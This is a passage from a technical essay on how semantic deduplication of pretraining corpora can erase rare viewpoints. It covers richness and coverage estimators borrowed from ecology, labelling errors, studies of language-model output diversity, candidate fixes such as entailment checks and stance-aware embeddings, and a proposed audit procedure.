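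A dominant view also makes the others harder to find. In *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity*, Gotelli, Chao and Colwell (2024) imagine two woods with 20 tree species each. In the first, all species are equally common, and two samples of 20 trees contain 15 and 13 species. In the second, one species makes up 81% of the trees, and two samples of 20 trees contain only three and four species.

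### Estimating the number of unseen views

Suppose an auditor labels 200 random documents on one question and finds 15 views. Six of these views appear in one document each, and three appear in two documents each. The common views reveal almost nothing about what the sample missed, because any sample would include them. The rare ones are informative, and ecologists use them in a formula called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao:

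estimated number of kinds = kinds seen + ((n − 1)/n) × f_1² / (2 f_2)

Here n is the sample size, f_1 is the number of views seen once and f_2 is the number seen twice. The second term is 199/200 × 36/6, or about 6, so the estimate is at least 21 views in total.

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains the reasoning for a version that counts traps instead of animals, and the same reasoning works for documents. Any of the 200 documents could have been drawn last. In 6 of those 200 cases, the last document would have introduced a new view, so unseen views should account for about 3% of all documents. In another 6 cases, it would have been the second to express its view, so the six views seen once should also account for about 3% of documents, or an average of 0.5% each. Unseen views are unlikely to be more common than that on average, so it takes at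 least six of them to make up 3%.

The estimate is a minimum because the unseen views could be much rarer. If each accounted for 0.1% of documents, there would be 30 of them. Chao and Colwell show that the estimate is nearly unbiased when the unseen kinds are about as common as those seen once. Opinions on the web seem unlikely to meet this condition, since some may appear in hundreds of documents and others in one or two.

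The estimate is also imprecise. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 33 unseen views. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, a 2025 paper that estimates how much of a language model's knowledge hasn't appeared in its outputs, describes the variance of a common estimator of this type as extremely high.

Reading more documents uncovers more viewpoints, but with diminishing returns. By Chao and Colwell's formulas, about 140 more documents should reveal three of the six missing views, but finding all six would take about 820 more.

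These calculations assume that the auditor draws documents independently. If a sample contains several copies of one text, a rare view appears more common than it is, and the formula gives too low an estimate. Ecologists have the same problem with flocks and herds, so they often record only whether each trap or plot contains a species. An auditor could likewise record which websites express each view, then apply the formula to the number of views found on exactly one site and the number found on exactly two.

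### How complete is the sample?

Coverage is the share of all documents on the question whose views appear somewhere in the sample. The estimate that Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, introduced uses the same counts:

coverage = 1 − (f_1/n) × (n − 1)f_1 / ((n − 1)f_1 + 2f_2)

Coverage for the 200 documents is 1 − 0.03 × 0.995, or about 97%. An auditor could truthfully report 97% coverage after missing at least 6 of 21 views, because coverage is measured in documents and few documents express the missing views.

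*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers another way to estimate the total, which is to divide the number of kinds seen by the coverage. The paper applies this to the meanings of a language model's answers. Here it gives 15/0.97, or 15.5 views, against Chao1's 21. The lower figure would be right if all views were equally common, but unseen views are usually rarer than those seen. The paper proposes a hybrid estimator instead. It also calculates that if a few meanings dominate in a typical way, ten answers will on average miss at least one meaning when there are more than four in total.

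### Comparing samples of equal coverage

Samples of equal size can give a misleading comparison. Chao and Jost use beetle counts from two tropical forest sites, one old-growth and one regrown. The regrown site's sample contained 140 species among 976 beetles, and the old-growth site's contained 112 among 237.

| How the samples are compared | Species in regrown forest | Species in old forest |
|---|---|---|
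| As collected | 140 | 112 |
| 237 beetles from each site | 70 | 112 |
| 65% coverage at each site | 31 | 112 |

Ecologists call the second and third comparisons rarefaction: randomly reducing the larger or more complete sample until it matches the other in size or coverage. With 237 beetles from each site, the regrown sample had 85% coverage and the old-forest sample only 65%, so comparing samples of equal size still understated the difference between the sites. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) also conclude that comparisons are more robust when samples have equal coverage than when they have equal sampling effort.

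The same problem affects deduplication. If a program deletes only true copies from the old-town corpus, the corpus shrinks from 1,000 documents to 380, but D still has five. A sample of 100 documents has a 41% chance of including D before deduplication and a 78% chance afterwards. The auditor would tend to find more views in the smaller corpus, although deduplication had added none.

Rarefaction allows a fair comparison of totals, but it discards documents, some of which may be the sample's only example of a view. An auditor who wants to know which views disappeared should keep the full sample.

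Sampling also works least well for richness, the number of distinct viewpoints, which is the measure that matters most here. Gotelli and colleagues describe richness as difficult to estimate accurately from incomplete samples and recommend estimating a minimum. Nearly unbiased estimates exist for diversity of order 2, but that measure gives rare views very little weight.

### How mistakes create false rare views

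If a labeller mistakes an ordinary document for one expressing a new view, that view will usually appear in no other document. Suppose this happens to 4 of the 200 documents, an error rate of 2%. The number of views seen once rises from 6 to 10, and the estimated number of unseen views nearly triples, from 6 to 17.

Microbiologists have the same difficulty, because a misread DNA sequence can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, simulated communities of 2,000 species in which 10% of sampled individuals were misclassified as new. In large samples without errors, the number of species seen only once fell as the sample grew, because second examples turned up, but with errors it kept rising. So if an auditor's count of views seen only once keeps rising in a large sample, many of those views may be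 mistakes.

Chiu and Chao also analysed virus DNA from pig faeces, in which 8,025 of 8,833 apparent kinds occurred once. Chao1 gave an estimate of 62,057 kinds. They then estimated the true number of kinds seen once from the numbers seen two, three and four times, which are less prone to error:

corrected f_1 = 2f_2²/(3f_3) + 2f_2 × (f_2/(3f_3) − f_3/(4f_4))

This reduced the 8,025 to 2,831 and the estimated total to 10,261. Two other published methods gave 1,990 and 846,113 for the same sample, so the choice of method can affect the result more than the data does.

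The correction needs more documents than a small audit provides. For example, if three views appeared twice, four appeared three times and one appeared four times, the corrected number of views seen once would be −3. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insects, reports adapting the method because sparse data could produce negative estimates.

According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, one common program for cleaning DNA data deletes sequences that appear only once and another keeps them, which makes their richness estimates hard to compare. In an audit of viewpoints, deleting views that appear only once would remove the rarest views in the sample and reduce the Chao1 estimate of missing views to zero. It would be better to have a person check each of these views.

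### The largest application to language models

Wright and colleagues have made the fullest use of these methods on language models, in a study first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested 27 models from four families, dating from late 2022 to August 2025. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay, on each of the 155 topics. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. It missed about one relevant claim for every four three-sentence passages, which the researchers accepted in return for more faithful wording.

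The study grouped claims that implied each other, then estimated coverage with the Chao–Jost formula. For each topic, it reduced the models' samples to the lowest coverage any model had reached and calculated Hill–Shannon diversity (the Hill number of order 1).

Diversity rose over roughly three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5's answers were more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o's. But no model matched the diversity of the first 40 Google results for each topic, which averaged 3,110 effective claims, 19% more than GPT-5's 2,621. Giving models web pages to draw on made their answers substantially more diverse.

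Larger models were less diverse. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 effective claims, while small ones had about 219 more and large ones about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and therefore repeat the same material. A larger model may therefore learn more minority views than a smaller one but express fewer of them.

The gap between GPT-5 and search is harder to interpret than the rise over time. The search samples were often less complete than the models' samples, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. But grouping errors could make the true gap smaller, because each claim that the software wrongly leaves out of a group can be miscounted as rare. Such errors might be more common in the search results, since web pages by many authors probably word the same claim in more ways than one model does. Wright and colleagues report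 only one overall error rate, about 14%, so we can't tell whether they were. Grouping errors are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between two models.

The study measures claims in models' answers, many of them factual, so it doesn't show which viewpoints a corpus contains. Differences between the models can't be attributed to deduplication either, because the models also differ in their data, size and later training. The topics all have reasonably developed Wikipedia articles, which excludes obscure disputes where a few deletions could remove a whole viewpoint. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results may not apply to later ones.

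### Why other studies find sameness

Other researchers, including Jiang and colleagues in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), report that language models keep giving similar answers. According to Wright and colleagues, that paper measured diversity by converting each answer to an embedding and averaging the cosine similarity of every pair.

Wright and colleagues applied this measure to the model answers from their own study, using a different embedding model. Most of the rise in diversity disappeared, as did the differences between small and large models. Only Gemma 1 and GPT-5 departed from a flat trend. Search results still scored as more diverse than the models' answers. The disagreement over whether models' answers are becoming more diverse therefore comes at least partly from the choice of measure.

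Like other pairwise scores, average similarity doesn't measure how many different positions a set of answers contains. Suppose 100 answers divide evenly between two positions, with a similarity of 1 within each position and 0.8 between them. The average is about 0.90. A set of 100 different positions, each with a similarity of 0.90 to every other, has the same average. Estève and colleagues found pairwise scores in 52 of the 188 language-research papers they surveyed. Only counts of kinds were more common, appearing in 78.

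The weakness of embeddings with negation also affects this measure. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation, using the same embedding model as *ManufactuBERT*. When they grouped claims by embedding alone, only 0.4% of the checked claims were missing from a group they belonged in, but an automated judge rated the groups less coherent, at 3.48 out of 5 instead of 4.17. Grouping by embedding alone therefore makes fewer claims look rare when they aren't, but it merges more claims that differ.

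Both findings could be right. A model may repeat the same main points in every answer, which keeps the average similarity high, while varying the details around them more widely. Answers can also become more alike after pretraining. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which tuning a model on human preferences concentrated its answers on fewer opinions. A narrow set of answers is therefore weak evidence that deduplication removed anything, and an auditor has to label the documents to find out what was lost.

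### Can models label viewpoints?

Nobody can read millions of documents, so a large audit needs a model to label them. Nie and colleagues tested how well models do this. They took 762 arguments for and against positions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating site. GPT-4o expanded each argument into five Reddit-style comments of about 100 words each.

In one test, a model received a post and all the listed arguments on its topic, about eight on average, and had to choose the argument behind the post. The table shows the percentage of 500 posts with each outcome for four of the twelve models and for people.

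| Labeller | Correct argument | Wrong argument, right side | Wrong side or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85.4 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.0 | 23.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| People | 90.6 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

Ten of the twelve models chose an argument on the correct side at least 80% of the time. They were less reliable at distinguishing between reasons on the same side. For example, models confused the argument that trophy hunting helps conservation with the argument that it benefits local communities. These are different viewpoints with the same stance, so an audit that relied on the models' labels could miss the loss of one of them.

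Nie and colleagues conclude that models rarely confuse opposite sides, but their figures support this only for some models. For six of the twelve, including GPT-4o, most errors were counted as confusing opposite sides. Some of these may be unusable answers rather than real confusion about stance, since one model scored only 10.4% on choosing the right side, far below chance.

In a second test, models and people counted the distinct opinions in passages where several posts expressed the same one. The best model was right 36% of the time, and people 44%. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high. Models seemed to count new wording as a new opinion, an error that creates false rare views. But these were the hardest passages, so the figure doesn't show that models overcount in general.

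In a third test, models had to identify which side a mixed passage favoured. The best model, GPT-4o, got 76% right, while people got 86%. Of the 34 passages that every model got wrong, 20 contained posts that conceded a point to the other side before rejecting it. Opinion essays often do this, so a labeller could count such an essay as supporting the side it opposes.

Newer models would probably score higher than those tested. But the matching test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because it supplied a complete list of arguments. A labeller working from a fixed list can't report arguments missing from it, and the least familiar views are the most likely to be left out.

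Even with an accurate labeller, an audit can miss the loss of a rare view. Suppose deduplication removes all five of view D's documents and reduces view A, the majority view, from 900 documents to 300. The labeller correctly labels four of D's five documents but also labels 1% of A's documents as D. The audit would then count 13 documents for D before deduplication and 3 afterwards, a survival rate of 23% for a view that is no longer in the data. Someone reading the 13 documents would find the mistake in minutes, but could have to read hundreds more to find D's fifth document, which was labelled as another view.

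## How can a pipeline remove copies and keep rare views?

The most direct way to protect rare views is to check that two texts express the same view before deleting one. Simpler remedies, such as a stricter similarity threshold, take less compute but leave more real copies in the corpus. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on opinions in a pretraining corpus, so the evidence comes from negated sentences, short arguments, images and general benchmarks.

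### A stricter threshold

The smallest change is to lower epsilon, which makes the similarity cutoff stricter. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues at Meituan measured a false-match rate of 65.8% for pairs with a similarity between 0.94 and 0.95, 42.2% between 0.96 and 0.98, and 34.8% between 0.98 and 0.99. The rate did not improve further above 0.99, where it was 37.5%. A cutoff above 0.98 would therefore delete fewer documents, but more than a third of the matches would still be false.

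The embedding model also affects how strict the cutoff must be. With the model used in *ManufactuBERT*, that paper's cutoff of 0.85 would merge Wright and colleagues' Claude Shannon test sentence with its negation, while a cutoff of 0.95 would keep both.

A high similarity threshold also leaves more paraphrases in the corpus. At 0.99, none of the models in the polar-bear example merged the sentence with its paraphrase. A campaign that rewords one article 500 times could therefore keep most of its versions in the corpus.

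A developer could limit this drawback by raising the threshold only for contested topics. Li and colleagues did something similar with the quality rules for CuraWeb. The usual rules would have kept only 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents, partly because they reject pages full of formulas. The team loosened the rules and exempted pages that a classifier labelled as mathematics, science or code, which left 34.2 billion documents. The classifier has about 300 million parameters and sorts pages into 26 themes and 105 finer categories. A developer could use the same kind of label to set a threshold of 0.99 for law and politics and 0.93 for everything else.

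The second threshold would need no new embeddings, because NVIDIA's software can run the comparisons before anyone chooses a cutoff. Deciding which pages cover contested subjects is harder. A classifier might label articles about the old-town car ban as travel, cars or shopping, and whether a subject is controversial can vary by country.

### A different survivor

FairDeDup leaves the threshold alone and changes which document survives. Its user first lists the concepts to protect. Slyman and colleagues listed 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. They wrote three captions for each and averaged the captions' embeddings to get one point per concept, called a prototype. The program then repeats four steps within each cluster:

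1. It picks an unprocessed image at random and finds every image within the threshold of it.
2. It looks up which concept has the lowest average similarity to the images it has already kept in that cluster.
3. It keeps the image in the group that is most similar to that concept's prototype, and updates the averages.
4. It marks the whole group as processed.

No averages exist yet for the first group in a cluster, so the program keeps the image with the highest average similarity to all the prototypes. In the LAION experiment, this selection took about an hour on a machine with 32 processors.

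The program keeps separate averages for each cluster so that it can't make up for a shortage of women among doctors by keeping more women among nurses. But this also means it can't balance groups that k-means has already separated, for example if pictures of male and female dancers fall into different clusters.

The rule also limits chains of deletions, because the kept image and the deleted images all lie within the threshold of the same randomly picked image. With an epsilon of 0.07, a deleted image can be at most 43 degrees from the one kept in its place, a similarity of 0.73. SemDeDup's chains have no such limit within a cluster.

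Slyman and colleagues note that the prototypes can represent anything the embedding model can score. For the car ban, a developer could write several short statements of each view and average their embeddings. Suppose the articles kept so far have an average similarity of 0.80 to the "for" prototype and 0.70 to the "against" prototype. In the next group, an opponent's article scores 0.79 on "against" and a supporter's scores 0.74. The program keeps the opponent's article, as intended.

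This works only if the embedding captures stance. If it mainly captures topic, a supporter's long article about the ban could score 0.80 on the "against" prototype, just above the opponent's 0.79. The program would then keep the supporter's article and count it as an opponent's.

A second obstacle is that someone must list the prototypes, and a view that nobody lists gets no protection. One set of demographic concepts can serve a whole image collection, but each question has its own viewpoints. The Kialo material that Nie and colleagues used contains 762 arguments on just 100 topics. A prototype can also be unlike almost everything in its cluster. The prototype for view D (ban only tourist coaches) might have the lowest average similarity in nearly every round, so the program would keep favouring texts that mention coaches, regardless of the views they express.

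Even with perfect prototypes, the rule keeps only one text from each group of matching texts. If a supporter's article and an opponent's match only each other, the rule still removes one. On the FACET photographs, FairDeDup recovered only part of what each demographic group had lost.

### Checking for agreement before deletion

A second check could stop the program from treating those two articles as duplicates. The embedding would still be used to find candidate pairs quickly, and a slower model would then check whether the texts agree. Wright and colleagues grouped claims this way, using an entailment model to test whether each claim implied the other.

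Requiring mutual entailment before deleting a document is stricter than necessary. Suppose one article opposes the car ban because of shops and disabled residents, and another only because of shops. The first implies the second but not the reverse, so a two-way test keeps both, even though deleting the second would lose no argument. A better rule might be to delete a document only if the one that stays implies every claim in it.

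This rule would also make chains of deletions harmless in principle, because if A implies everything in B, and B implies everything in C, then A implies everything in C. Similarity isn't transitive, so SemDeDup can delete C because it resembles B, and B because it resembles A, leaving only A even if A doesn't resemble C.

A stricter threshold keeps a lone dissenting article, but it also keeps five hundred rewordings of one campaign article. With the check, the program can still delete the rewordings because they agree with one another, and it keeps the dissenting article because that article doesn't agree with its neighbours.

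An entailment model's mistakes usually leave extra copies in the corpus. Wright and colleagues' groups sometimes left out claims that belonged in them, and in a deduplication pipeline each omission would leave a redundant document. It is more dangerous for the model to find agreement where there is none. An essay may present an argument in full before rejecting it, and a model could wrongly conclude that the essay endorses the argument.

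The second model also has to distinguish stance, not just relevance. Sparacino and colleagues applied an ordinary reranker, which scores relevance, to the results of an embedding model they had tuned for stance. The share of retrieved arguments on the wrong side rose from 2% to 35.3%. A relevance check would therefore allow many deletions that it should block.

The main objection is the amount of computation required. CuraWeb's semantic pass removed about 1.55 billion documents, so checking each against one match in both directions would take 3.1 billion comparisons. Web documents are also much longer than the single claims that Wright and colleagues compared, so another model would first have to split each document into claims. Limiting the check to contested topics would make it practical. If those topics accounted for 1% of deletions, 31 million comparisons between documents would be enough.

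NVIDIA's software selects only the closest higher-ranked match for each document. If that match expresses a different view but the next closest is a true copy, a pipeline that checks only the first match would keep the document despite the duplication.

### Embeddings that register stance

Changing the embedding addresses the same error earlier in the pipeline. Cao proposes a method that needs no retraining. Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions, one from each position in the two lists of numbers. Cao takes sets of three sentences (an original, a paraphrase and a negation) and measures how much more each position contributes to the original's similarity with the paraphrase than to its similarity with the negation. The average for position k, divided by the largest average, is v_k. The position's weight is then

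w_k = e^(a × v_k) / (e^(a × v_1) + e^(a × v_2) + …)

The program multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight before calculating the cosine. The setting *a* controls how much extra weight goes to positions that register negation.

The simplified embedding from earlier, with a stance part of length 1 and a remainder of length 6, shows why this could help. Two articles that differed only in stance had a similarity of 0.95, and two that agreed but used different examples had 0.91. Doubling the stance part lowers the first similarity to 0.80 and raises the second to 0.92. A cutoff of 0.90 would still merge the agreeing pair but would now keep both opposing articles.

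The measured gains are smaller. Across eight recent models, average accuracy at telling a paraphrase from a simple negation rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with people's similarity ratings fell by about one point on a 100-point scale. On the harder test with antonyms, weights learned from only 200 examples of that test raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, and using 1,000 examples added little. But weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on the harder test by only 2.4 points. They would probably transfer even less well to opposing essays, which may contain no negation. The method is still worth trying because it can reuse stored embeddings and so takes little extra compute.

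Sparacino and colleagues retrained the models instead. Each training example contained a query such as "Find arguments supporting" followed by a claim, an argument on the requested side, and one on the other side. Training moved the query towards the first argument and away from the second. This cut Qwen3-Embedding-8B's stance error to 2%.

Tuning made the model more sensitive to stance and less sensitive to subject. On a separate set, the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side but addressed the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. In deduplication, the same fault could raise the measured similarity between an essay against the car ban and an essay against closing a library.

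The researchers partly repaired this by making two thirds of the wrong answers off-topic. They also used a language model to rewrite half of the remaining opposing arguments, reversing the stance but keeping similar wording. On a third set of arguments, off-topic results fell from 11.7% after the first tuning to 9.8% with the mixed examples and 7.8% with the rewritten ones. Only the largest model managed both tasks. BGE-Large, which is close in size to NVIDIA's default embedding model, ended with a stance error of 23.2%. To get the largest model's result, a developer would have to process the corpus with a model about 27 times as large as the default.

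These models also expect an instruction, which deduplication doesn't provide. One solution is to train on pairs of texts. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) applies stance-aware sentence embeddings to opinion mining and describes them as needing less computation and being more robust than classifying each text. Another solution is to score every article on the car ban against a query for supporting arguments and one for opposing arguments, then deduplicate each side separately. In either case, the program could require a match on both the ordinary embedding and the stance embedding before deleting anything. The ordinary embedding would help keep it from confusing topics.

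### Lower weights instead of deletion

He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, delete nothing. They lower the chance that training will draw a document with common wording. A simple statistical model estimates the probability of each token from the three before it. A document's commonness, p, is the geometric mean of those probabilities, which prevents long documents from scoring lower just because they are long. The researchers sort the documents by commonness, divide them into equal segments, and give segment k the weight

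W_k = C × (1/p_k)^T

Here p_k is the commonness value that marks segment k, T sets how steeply the weights fall, and C makes the weights add up to 1. In the main experiments there were 20 segments, and the highest weight was about ten times the lowest.

He and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens. Average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.8% with the original web text, 37.4% with a version deduplicated by MinHash and 38.6% with the weights. The MinHash version had also been through other cleaning, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Models trained on the MinHash version did better than those trained with the weights on two tests of factual questions. On corpora that others had already deduplicated, models trained with the weights still reached the same perplexity in at least 26% fewer steps. Calculating commonness took seven hours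 on four processor cores, which is negligible compared with the computation needed for training.

This weighting is weak at preserving viewpoints because it measures how common a document's wording is, rather than its viewpoint. "The council should ban cars" and "the council should not ban cars" would get similar weights, so neither sentence would displace the other. But a rare argument in everyday language would get a low weight, while a page of keyword spam could get a high one. The model also may not train on every document kept in the corpus. If training draws each document in the rarest-worded segment once on average, it draws each document in the most common segment only 0.1 times on average.

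A weight based on meaning would suit this purpose better. A document with m semantic duplicates could get a weight of 1/(m + 1), so that ten matching articles together count as one. If one dissenting article were grouped with nine mainstream ones, its chance of being seen in a single pass would be one in ten, the same as its chance of surviving random deletion. Over ten passes with fresh draws, its chance of appearing at least once would rise to 65%. Under random deletion it would stay at one in ten, because deleted articles don't return in later passes.

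Two newer pipelines also adjust how often documents appear, with opposite effects on copies. CuraWeb's last step draws documents by a score weighted 60% on estimated value and 40% on diversity, favouring documents in sparse clusters far from others. *FineWeb2* describes "rehydration", which repeats documents after deduplication, taking into account how much they were originally duplicated. Rehydration helped even languages that gained little from deduplication. But if it repeats widely copied documents more, it gives widely distributed views back some of the advantage that deduplication removed.

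### Sampling for variety

The most thorough change is to build a smaller corpus from texts chosen for their variety. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* reports such an experiment with French text. The researchers started with a random 5% of a 2.4-billion-word collection and scanned the rest sentence by sentence. Each time they found a set number of sentences that would raise the entropy of the words in the sample, they added the one that would raise it most. Each run took less than four hours of processor time.

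They then trained several versions of ModernBERT, a model for analysing text, on the results. After ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks, models trained on about 150 million words of varied text performed about as well as a model trained on the whole collection, but so did models trained on random samples of the same size. The varied text had a clear advantage on only two tasks, and only when the researchers froze the pretrained part of the model. On one of those tasks, models trained on varied text scored 61.5 against 51.9. With samples of 400 million words, the advantage mostly disappeared.

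The experiment concerns vocabulary, and a corpus with varied vocabulary doesn't necessarily have varied opinions. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the opinion it expresses but hardly changes the word counts, while adding a list of plant names changes them a lot. The method could therefore assemble a corpus that covers many subjects but contains only one opinion on each.

A developer with labelled documents could apply the same procedure to views. Adding a document raises the entropy of the views when its view's share is below 1 divided by the order-1 Hill number. For the old-town corpus that limit is 1/1.47, or 68%, so adding a document for any view except A would raise the entropy. Repeating the step pushes the views towards equal shares, which is one of several possible targets.

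### An audit that a team could run

A team needs to know what its pipeline deletes before choosing among these remedies. The audit proposed below combines existing methods, and nobody appears to have tested the combination.

1. Choose about 20 disputed questions. Take some from public debate and find others by reading random documents, so that the list includes obscure disputes. Set five aside for the end.
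2. Save the corpus immediately before and after the semantic step, along with the match that triggered each deletion.
3. Collect up to 2,000 documents on each question from the earlier version. Have a model label their views, and have people check every view that appears in fewer than ten documents. The labellers shouldn't know which documents the program deleted.
4. Calculate each view's survival rate for documents and again for distinct texts, counting a text as surviving if at least one copy remains.
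5. Compare the Hill numbers before and after, from order 0 to order 2, at equal coverage.
6. Read a random sample of deleted documents beside their matches, and count the pairs that disagree.
7. Change one setting, run the audit again, and confirm the result on the five reserved questions.

For the second step, a team using NVIDIA's software has to keep the original text and the similarity results, because the software's list of deletions contains only document identifiers. The program also rounds its calculations to 16 bits by default, but NVIDIA recommends 32 bits when users need to know exactly which neighbour was closest.

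The fourth step should include a confidence interval for each view's survival rate. Suppose 36.5% of all texts survive, but only 6 of the 40 that express one view. That view's survival rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. The interval excludes the overall rate, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. If none of a view's 5 texts survive, the interval runs from 0 to 43%, which includes the overall rate, so the loss could be due to chance. With 20 questions and eight views each, about 8 of the 160 intervals would miss the true rate by chance.

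Reading the deleted pairs can settle questions the intervals leave open, because each pair shows why the program deleted a document. But if a team reads 300 pairs and finds no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 1%.

The team can also use the pairs to choose a remedy. If the texts in many pairs disagree with each other, the pipeline needs an agreement check or a better embedding. If they agree but a rare view has shrunk to a single text, the matching works, and the team should decide how many versions of a view to keep. If a view's texts are disappearing no faster than they would under random deletion, the pipeline may be deleting too much.

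### Which proportions should the corpus have?

An audit can show how each view's share changed, but someone has to decide what the shares should be. Suppose correct deduplication of the old-town corpus leaves 300 distinct texts for view A, 60 for B (shops), 15 for C (disabled residents) and 5 for D. Suppose a survey also finds that 55% of residents hold view A, 25% B, 15% C and 5% D. The table shows how four targets would divide 380 documents of training text. The figures in brackets are the average number of times each distinct text would appear.

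| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the original corpus | 342 (1.1) | 30 (0.5) | 6 (0.4) | 2 (0.4) |
| Shares in the population | 209 (0.7) | 95 (1.6) | 57 (3.8) | 19 (3.8) |
| Equal shares | 95 (0.3) | 95 (1.6) | 95 (6.3) | 95 (19) |
| At least 15 documents per view | 290 (1.0) | 60 (1.0) | 15 (1.0) | 15 (3.0) |

Restoring the original shares means discarding half of B's distinct texts and repeating some of A's. Reposting then regains the influence that deduplication removed, so the restoration is hard to defend as neutral.

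Matching the population may be fairer, but the developer has to choose which population. For a model with users in many countries, it could be the residents, everyone who speaks the language or everyone who uses the model. Surveys also tend to measure whether people support a policy, and less often their reasons, so the developer can't use them to set the shares of B and C separately.

Equal shares depend on how the developer divides the views. If the developer counts C's three arguments as separate views, there are six views and A's share falls from a quarter to a sixth. Equal shares also require each of D's texts to appear 19 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies suggest that repeating a few texts teaches a model to recite them more than to use what they contain.

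Setting a minimum for each view is the smallest change. It guards against views disappearing without requiring anyone to decide how common each one should be. The minimum works best when the developer meets it with different texts, which is a reason to relax deduplication for views that have only a few.

Slyman and colleagues faced a similar choice with images. They designed FairDeDup to boost groups that are under-represented on the internet, but scored image searches against each group's share of the test collection. They also argue that preserving the original data's bias is at least better than magnifying it.

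*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues, helps connect these targets to a model's purpose. It distinguishes three kinds of model: those whose answers match the distribution of views in a population, those that present the range of reasonable views in one answer, and those that can adopt a particular perspective on request. These are goals for a model's answers, which later training also affects. Still, population shares suit the first goal, while a minimum for each view suits the other two, because they depend more on the model knowing each view than on favouring it in proportion.

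### Would this also protect falsehood, hatred and spam?

A program that keeps rare texts will keep some that are false or hateful. Developers should remove these with filters designed for that purpose, because deduplication is poorly suited to it. Deduplication that works correctly always leaves one copy of a text, so it can make a falsehood less frequent but can't remove it. It can also delete a correction, because an article that quotes a conspiracy theory at length before refuting it may closely match the original, and only the higher-ranked of the two is kept.

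CuraWeb filters out unwanted pages in separate steps, so its developers could examine what each step removed. A blocklist of spam and adult sites helped reduce 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion, and a later filter rejected pages with low safety scores. The developers found that the later filter rejected pages mainly for defects such as garbled text, and seldom for their accuracy or opinions.

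Explicit filters also make mistakes, as the audits of word lists and toxicity classifiers found. But someone can read an explicit rule, count what it removes and object to it, whereas a similarity threshold can delete views that nobody chose to remove.

Requiring a minimum number of documents per viewpoint is harder to defend. Where the evidence is overwhelming, a minimum could force the developer to repeat a false claim in the training data, so it should apply only to questions on which informed people reasonably disagree. Choosing those questions is a political judgement, and publishing the list would let others challenge it.

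The agreement check doesn't work on spam. A page of keywords makes no claims, so an entailment model can't detect agreement between two such pages, and the program would keep them all. The check should therefore cover only documents that argue for something, and the ordinary threshold should still apply to templates and keyword lists.
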